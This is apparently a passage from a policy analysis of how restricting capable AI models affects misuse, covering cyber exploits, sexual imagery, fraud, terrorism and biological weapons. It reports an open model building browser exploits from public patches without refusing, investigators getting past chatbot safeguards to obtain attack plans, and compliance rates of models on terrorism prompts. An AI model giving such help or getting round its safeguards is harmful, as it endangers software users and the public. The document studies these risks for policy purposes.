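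Public vulnerability records give a rough idea of how much work was done during the delay. Epoch AI counted high-severity and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Companies often publish such records when they release a fix, so many of these flaws were probably patched. The figures don't show how many users installed the patches.

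It's also unclear how much of this required Mythos Preview. Glasswing greatly increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw in it. Its advantage elsewhere may have been that it could prove a flaw was real by building an exploit, which saves people from checking false alarms.

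Z.ai's models also found flaws, more than 2,400 by the company's count, including over 1,000 serious ones. The company offers scans to open-source maintainers and says the world needs an "open shield", a slogan that also promotes its models. Still, defenders outside Glasswing, who had no access to Mythos Preview, could use GLM-5.3 once its weights were released.

### When a fix helps the attacker

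The patch gap is the time between a developer publishing a fix in its source code and users receiving the update. During the gap, anyone can try to work out the flaw from the fix and attack people who still have the old version. This used to take a lot of time and skill.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could produce a working attack on each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. The attacks could have stolen files, passwords and login details from someone who only visited the attacker's web page. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. Neither GLM-5.3 nor the companies hosting it ever refused, although the researchers had presented the work as a security exercise.

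The price is slightly misleading, because Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. A criminal would have to do some of that work too. Epoch AI spent another $100,000 on Chrome without producing a successful attack. The researchers don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome would withstand better prompts or a better open model. Epoch AI doesn't sell a competing model, so it has less at stake in the result than Anthropic or Z.ai.

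The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the Firefox version released on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder in future.

Firefox was still vulnerable weeks after the restricted period ended, even though Mozilla had been one of Glasswing's partners and had rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers. Glasswing may have removed many old flaws from the browser, but a head start can't remove flaws that defenders discover later, and each new fix gives attackers another clue. Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements until the update ships (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*), but GLM-5.3 still recognised them.

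Developers can shorten the gap by shipping updates more often, and Firefox and Chrome now ship them every week. But an attacker who can build an attack in 12 hours still has most of that week to use it. Ament and colleagues also suggest keeping fixes private until the update is ready, which is harder for open-source projects that do their work in public.

### The disclosures and attacks of October

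About eight weeks after the weights were released, so many serious flaws and break-ins came to light within a few days that people began to talk of "Black October". The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) covers the argument over how much AI contributed.

The biggest scare concerned two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Silcock (2026) explains in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that two security firms, Calif and Wiz, found them separately with the help of the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Calif was working in an OpenAI programme and Wiz belongs to Google, so both had reason to publicise what AI had found.

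A 2024 audit had already found one of the two flaws, but the PHP Foundation did not fix it, partly because nobody could see how to exploit it. The flaw became an emergency because of a model that is good at building exploits.

Word of the flaws leaked early, and the PHP Group released the patch a day ahead of schedule, on 21 October. According to Silcock, attackers were already exploiting the flaws by then. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit, and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours too soon. Some critics think people exaggerated the danger, since some supposed exploits worked only on servers that were already badly exposed.

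GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage code, disclosed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. It affected versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). An attacker soon tried to exploit it on the server of Alpine Linux, a free operating system. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that Alpine rebuilt the server and discovered that updating GitLab alone had not fixed the underlying flaw. Even an organisation that patches promptly can therefore stay exposed without knowing it.

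Other attacks had no obvious connection to AI. *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a gang that broke into a maritime IT supplier and used it to reach more than 40 ports and shipping companies. The gang had listed its victims by 12 October, before the PHP and GitLab announcements.

None of these accounts traces an attack to an open-weight model. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an automated news summary, comes closest. It reports that Microsoft linked a break-in at the software company ConnectWise to a Chinese-aligned group using an open framework for AI hacking agents. Such a framework directs a model through a task, but the model itself can be closed, so the report doesn't show which model the group used.

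Attackers use open-weight models too. The Japanese institute mentions a report of attackers running one on hijacked cloud machines. Anthropic and OpenAI can trace attacks to their own models by reading their logs, but nobody can do that for a model on private hardware. Public cases would therefore involve mostly closed models even if criminals preferred open ones.

October's disclosures are poor evidence that GLM-5.3 caused a wave of harm, since defenders using closed models found the best-known flaws. But they do show that many flaws were still undiscovered when the 143-day delay ended.

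### Would an open Mythos have been manageable?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks people overstated the danger of Mythos Preview. In early October he argued that if the model's weights had become public in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability, its weights had been available for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. He expected that an open Mythos would have caused more security incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than suddenly increasing the risk. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, repeats that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

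Lambert returned to the question on 30 October, after the PHP and GitLab disclosures, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being "nervous about it" and to not being a cybersecurity expert. Lambert concedes that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry has to change how it works, and gives more credit to people who had warned of instability rather than catastrophe. But Lambert points out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. The Firefox attack, for example, still needs victims to visit the attacker's page.

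Others had predicted much worse. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos", because attackers would have unknown flaws to exploit in nearly all software. Anthropic warned that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences. It was announcing a restricted product at the time and stood to gain if customers and governments believed the warning.

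In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries about a different threshold. Criminals who can run a fairly capable model privately could manage teams of hacking agents through a whole break-in without a provider watching. On this view, an attacker might do more damage with a weaker private model than with a stronger one whose provider keeps logs. If Saxe is right, the dangerous release had already happened in June, with GLM-5.2.

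Lambert's evidence counts against the most alarming forecasts, at least as they apply to GLM-5.3. If it could cripple society within weeks, there would be signs of that even without reliable attribution. But this is weaker evidence about what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. GLM-5.3 was roughly level with Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, but behind it on broader measures. It also arrived after defenders had spent 143 days finding and fixing flaws, including some that attackers could have exploited with an open Mythos. The relative calm of September could mean that the delay was unnecessary or that it worked.

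Lambert's scenario also differs from the choice Anthropic faced, because Anthropic wasn't planning to publish the weights. Its realistic alternative was to offer Mythos Preview to everyone as a hosted model with filters, as it did with Fable 5 in June (apart from that model's shutdown). Attackers would then have needed a jailbreak or a stolen account rather than a download. Even if publishing the weights would have been a disaster, that wouldn't prove that Anthropic needed to limit the hosted model to 40 organisations.

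### The value of delay

Let *D* be the length of the delay in weeks. Let *r* be the number of exploitable flaws that defenders remove from systems in use each week, minus the new flaws that arrive with new code. By the time attackers get the capability, defenders have reduced the exposure by

*D* × *r*.

Here *D* was about 20. Nobody has published *r*, but suppose that each week defenders removed 200 of the flaws found through Glasswing, and no new ones appeared. They would have removed 4,000 by 28 August, leaving at least 6,000 of the 10,000 open. If users had installed only half of those fixes, the reduction would have been 2,000.

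If software companies add new flaws as fast as they remove old ones, *r* is zero and even a long delay leaves attackers with as many targets as before. The delay would still prevent attacks while it lasted, a benefit the formula leaves out. The formula also counts every flaw equally, although a flaw in a browser with 200 million users matters more than one in a program few people use. *r* probably falls over time, as defenders fix the easy flaws and are left with old devices whose makers no longer issue updates.

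Wider access can increase *r*, because more defenders look for flaws in their own software. It can also shorten *D* by giving people more chances to steal or copy the model. Organisations outside Glasswing couldn't use Mythos Preview to check their systems, and some of the software that most needed checking presumably belonged to them.

Lawfare argues that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. It recommends that they tighten security across government and business instead. In the formula, that means raising *r* because *D* will run out regardless. But better security takes time to put in place, so even someone who accepts this argument should want some delay.

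It's impossible to tell from this case how much of the benefit came from the restriction and how much from the patching campaign, because they began on the same day as parts of one programme and the effect of each depends on the other. Without Glasswing, the delay would have given defenders time but less help in using it. If Anthropic had run the same campaign alongside an open release, defenders would have found the same flaws while attackers were already exploiting them. Separating the two effects would also require cases in which each measure was used alone.

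The length of the delay has more than one possible cause too. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise on hacking tasks, and might have reached this level in August whatever Anthropic did. Z.ai might also have got there sooner if it could have copied Mythos Preview's answers. Only the time the restriction added should count towards its benefit.

A partial test might compare software from Glasswing partners with similar software from companies outside the programme, before and after 28 August. If the patching worked, attacks on the partners' products should have risen less once GLM-5.3 was available. But Anthropic chose partners whose software was especially important, which also makes it more attractive to attackers. OpenAI was also helping many other companies at the same time. The comparison would mostly measure the effect of the patching campaign. Measuring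 the effect of the restriction would require knowing what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview between April and August.

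## How displacement differs by type of misuse

AI misuse has no single displacement rate, partly because open models can replace restricted ones for some kinds of misuse but not others. In May 2026, no open model matched Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits, but many open models had been able to make fake nudes of real people, such as classmates, for years. Evidence about displacement in one kind of misuse may therefore not apply to another.

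Four features account for much of the difference:

1. How capable a model the harm requires. If a small, old model is good enough, there is no capability lag, and a blocked user loses little by switching.
2. How skilled and patient the misuser is. An impulsive person gives up at an obstacle that a professional gets past in an afternoon.
3. How many attempts the harm takes. Someone who needs thousands of answers gives the provider thousands of chances to notice. But they can also spread the effort of setting up a substitute over all those answers. If setup costs $2,000, that is two cents a message for a gang that sends 100,000 of them.
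4. Whether one success is enough for disaster. If it is, a restriction can stop nearly everyone and still fail at its main purpose.

### Sexual images of real people and children

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. On 9 January X limited image requests to paying subscribers. Five days later it said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone. Reuters reporters who then tested Grok still got sexualised images from most of their requests.

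All of these users had alternatives to Grok. In 2025 the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models built to imitate identifiable people, 96% of them women. People had downloaded the models almost 15 million times, and making a new one took as few as 20 photographs.

Downloadable models were probably a poor substitute for Grok, because so many images appeared on X only once Grok could make them from a one-line request. Most of the people involved had apparently not made such images before, which suggests that a properly enforced limit on Grok would end much of this misuse rather than move it. The comparison isn't exact, because many of Grok's images were milder than what the downloadable models produce. X also let people post the result under the woman's own photograph, which gave them an audience that a private model can't provide.

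"Nudify" websites, which undress a person in an uploaded photo, are a closer substitute because they take no skill to use. The publication Indicator found that 85 of them averaged a combined 18.5 million visitors a month in the first half of 2025. The natural way to test where Grok's users went is to compare visits before and after 14 January 2026, though news coverage of the scandal may also have sent people to these sites.

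People who make sexual images of children have strong reasons to avoid any company that keeps records. Casper (2025) explains in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that they favour open models because these work offline, where there are few opportunities to moderate the content. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Part of that rise could reflect where its analysts looked, and the count doesn't show which models were used to make the videos. Still, tighter filters on hosted models seem unlikely to have prevented much of the rise.

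Filters on hosted models can still help with other kinds of misuse, such as making fake nude images. Princeton Engineering (2024) notes that Microsoft quickly fixed its image generator after people used it to make nude pictures of Taylor Swift. But people have also made many such images with offshoots of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, and image generators are so cheap to train and run that there are too many potential misusers to police. Restrictions probably stop many impulsive users from making these images, but very few determined ones.

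### Fraud

Fraudsters don't need the best model. A romance scam requires writing fluently and patiently in the victim's language, which many models can do. Scammers want volume and convenience from AI.

Investigators have mostly caught scammers using popular hosted models, though this is partly because using a hosted model leaves records. Former workers at scam compounds in South-East Asia told Reuters in 2025 that they had routinely used ChatGPT. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes scam operations probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. The Chinese studio that ran fake dating apps used Claude.

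That studio is also the best available evidence on whether restrictions displace scammers. It bought access to Claude through resellers despite Anthropic's regional ban, so the ban changed where it bought access but did not prevent the fraud. None of these reports tracks a scammer after a ban to show whether later messages came from another model, a new account or a person.

A person typing is a realistic substitute. Scam compounds already have large staffs, and they ran romance scams before chatbots existed. A complete and unavoidable ban on AI would make them slower, and probably worse at foreign languages, but they would still be in business. The benefit of the restriction is then the difference in output. If a worker can keep up 20 conversations with AI and eight without it, a ban that nobody evades cuts the conversations by 60%. If three-quarters of the workers find another model that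 is just as good, the cut is only 15%. (The numbers are invented.)

Scammers are easier to catch because they hold so many conversations, and they lose some money and time whenever an account is closed. Since each conversation earns little on average, even a small rise in costs might make the least profitable scams not worth running.

A filter that blocks discussion of scams would also turn away potential victims. OpenAI estimated in the same report that people use ChatGPT to check whether something is a scam up to three times as often as scammers use it to run one, though the company has an interest in publishing that figure.

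Bengio and colleagues say AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented, but systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited. So nobody can say what fraction of this fraud is displaced by restrictions. The four features suggest that the fraction is high for organised gangs and lower for individuals.

### Terrorism

Much of what terrorists ask AI models is not obviously about terrorism. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, that they had begun using AI years earlier. The research draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. In one story from it, retold in Ingram's *The Handler Was the App*, fighters on motorcycles kept dying in the trenches around military bases, so a commander asked a chatbot how to get a bike across. The fighters tuned their engines,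 practised the jump, and later took a base.

The story relies on former fighters' memories, and the practice may have mattered more than the chatbot. But it is hard to see how a filter could block questions about jumping a motorcycle over a ditch without also blocking many motorcyclists who ask for harmless reasons.

Models also answer many plainly dangerous requests. Hadley (2026), writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, the British non-profit that Hadley runs. The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each prompt was a single question, with no jailbreak or second try. The testers framed the requests in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as research.

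| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Full refusals | 57% of responses |
| A warning followed by the full answer anyway | 15% of responses |
| Real help beyond what a web search would find | About a third of responses |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Compliance by two open-weight models stripped of their safeguards | 89% and 100% |

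The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about planning and avoiding detection. Hadley says planning and avoiding detection are closer to what terrorist organisations do day to day.

Hadley calls every figure a lower bound because a real user would keep trying. That is a fair point about persistence, but helping someone who says they are a researcher is sometimes correct. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the group's list, and the average gives every model equal weight regardless of how many people use it.

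A user whom one model refuses can ask another, so the average refusal rate isn't the most useful number for studying displacement. If each model refused 57% of the time and refusals were independent, someone who tried five models would be refused by all five only about 6% of the time (0.57 to the fifth power). The true figure must be higher, because most models refuse the same blatant requests. But the safest models in the pilot, Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, can do little to stop a user from trying other models.

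CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism later tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed. One complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough for a model to fail. That standard is harsh for a product with millions of users, but sensible where one answer could do great damage.

Users can bypass safeguards even on the best-known AI services. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, released the results of covert tests on common AI platforms, which Juelich identifies as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that its investigators obtained viable attack plans. Gliha and Freeman (2026) explain in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that the investigators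 had to get past safeguards to do so. The plans included attacks on an electrical grid. Carrying out an attack takes more than a viable plan, and the tests don't show how much the plans improved on what the investigators could have written themselves. But the results suggest that a would-be attacker may not need to leave the mainstream services.

### Would terrorists switch to stripped models?

Some terrorism researchers doubt that AI will change terrorism much. Hadley summarises Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, as arguing that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that they have always preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect.

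Hadley accepts most of the sceptics' argument but draws the opposite conclusion. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed is cheap, easy to adapt and invisible to any provider, so by the sceptics' own criteria it should appeal to terrorists. This argument is clever but not yet convincing, because the best open models need data-centre hardware, and a phone app is simpler to use than even a small model that users must set up themselves. Hadley's stronger point is that somebody in a permissive country could host a large model without safeguards and sell access to anyone with an account, so users wouldn't need the hardware themselves.

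So far the cases are spread across many products. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Some of the attackers would have killed without AI, so not all of these deaths can be attributed to it. The list also depends on investigators finding the conversations with AI.

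Access restrictions probably have some effect on impulsive or isolated individuals, who may give up or reveal themselves to a provider. Organised groups have more patience and more people. Much of what they want is ordinary help with translation, repairs or planning, which a model could still provide even if it refused every dangerous request.

### Biological weapons

Very few people try to make biological weapons, and most who have tried had little success. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) concludes that since the 11 September 2001 attacks, terrorists have experimented only with crude weapons of mass destruction with low lethality.

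GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides the risk into stages: the number of people with the intent and resources to attempt an attack, their chances of technical and operational success, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number who would then die. A restriction on AI mainly affects the chances of technical and operational success. It may stop a model from helping someone through laboratory work, but it doesn't change how contagious a disease is.

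Two trials published in early 2026 tested how much coaching helps, with rather different results. In the first, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while doing harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for stages of work with a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and so few people completed the core set that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The second trial tested novices on written biology problems at a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without.

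The trials suggest that AI supplied a lot of knowledge but much less hands-on skill. The laboratory trial took place in mid-2025, though, and today's models are far stronger, so the 5.2% figure for novices may not hold. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon.

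Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if governments also required checks on orders for synthetic DNA and AI companies kept such models closed and well guarded. These are opinions about something that has never been observed, though 59% of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

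The drop to 0.4% depends on there being no good substitute. If an equally capable open-weight model were available, the AI measures in that package would be much less effective, but the checks on DNA orders would still apply whichever model the buyer had used.

It isn't clear how close open models are. OpenAI's worst-case test of its own open model was reassuring about biology, but that was in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. By June 2026 an open model roughly matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. But open models may lag by a different amount in biology, and failing to rule out that a model would help is weaker evidence than showing that it would. Casper says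 that filtering the training data makes open models about ten times as resistant to tampering. Even so, current techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile training.

The people most likely to succeed are a small group with training, money and a laboratory. They would also be the least bothered by switching models, and might need AI least. A restriction matters most for people with some skill who are stuck on a problem that a good model could solve.

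### Why the average misleads

The total harm from fake nudes or scams is roughly the sum of many separate harms, so halving the misuse prevents about half the harm, depending on how severe the prevented cases are. This doesn't hold for misuse in which a single event could do more harm than all the others combined.

Suppose a restriction affects 1,000 people who ask about dangerous pathogens. Of these, 999 are curious, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The other person has a real plan and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one.

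| Restriction | Share of users stopped | Fall in the risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops 990 of the curious users and doesn't affect the planner | 99% | 9% |
| Stops 100 of the curious users and halves the planner's chance of success | 10% | 46% |

The second restriction has a displacement rate of 90% and is about five times as good as the first. These numbers are invented, but nobody could distinguish the two restrictions by surveying users. A restriction's benefit depends on how much worse the planner's best remaining option is. If an open model gives the planner a 2% chance of success and a well-guarded hosted model gives 1%, better safeguards on the hosted model do not reduce the planner's chance of success.

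Waiting to see what happens wouldn't settle it either. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 86% at a yearly risk of 1.5%, and 96% at 0.4%. A quiet decade is likely either way, so it would be very weak evidence that the safeguards had worked. The number of people trying to cause one could also change for unrelated reasons. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), for example, more wars between smaller powers would probably raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the main weakness of such risk estimates is the list of possible disasters, because analysts can't assign a probability to something they haven't thought of.

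In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) make nine falsifiable predictions about a first major attack using cyber, biological or chemical means. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage (Pazzanese, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026). In the same interview, Casper expects the attack to involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one.

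The prediction that the first attack will use an open or poorly safeguarded model is plausible, since attackers have good reason to avoid the best-guarded services. But it is a little too easy to confirm, because after an attack that used a closed model, nearly everyone would call its safeguards poor. The prediction is testable only if someone defines "poorly safeguarded" beforehand. If it is right, further tightening by the most careful companies would do little to prevent a first attack, and the most important restriction would be whichever one the least careful developer of a capable model failed to apply. If the attack used an open model, nobody could withdraw the model to prevent a copycat.

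| Misuse | Features that matter most | Likely effect of restricting hosted models | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual images | Cheap open models suffice; many users are impulsive, but those seeking images of children are often determined | Stops many casual users; moves few of the determined ones, who already use open models | Fair on the supply of substitutes, poor on where blocked users go |
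| Fraud | Ordinary models suffice; gangs need high volume and can spread the cost of switching | Raises costs and exposes some gangs; most organised fraud continues | Good individual cases, no measure of displacement |
| Terrorism | Much of the help is ordinary; skill and patience vary widely | May stop or expose isolated individuals; groups can rephrase requests or switch | Fair on what models will answer, poor on what difference it makes to attacks |
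| Biological weapons | Few people try; laboratory skill is scarce; one success could be a disaster | Depends on whether AI help is what the attacker lacks and how good open models are | A few trials with older models and expert forecasts; no direct evidence on displacement |
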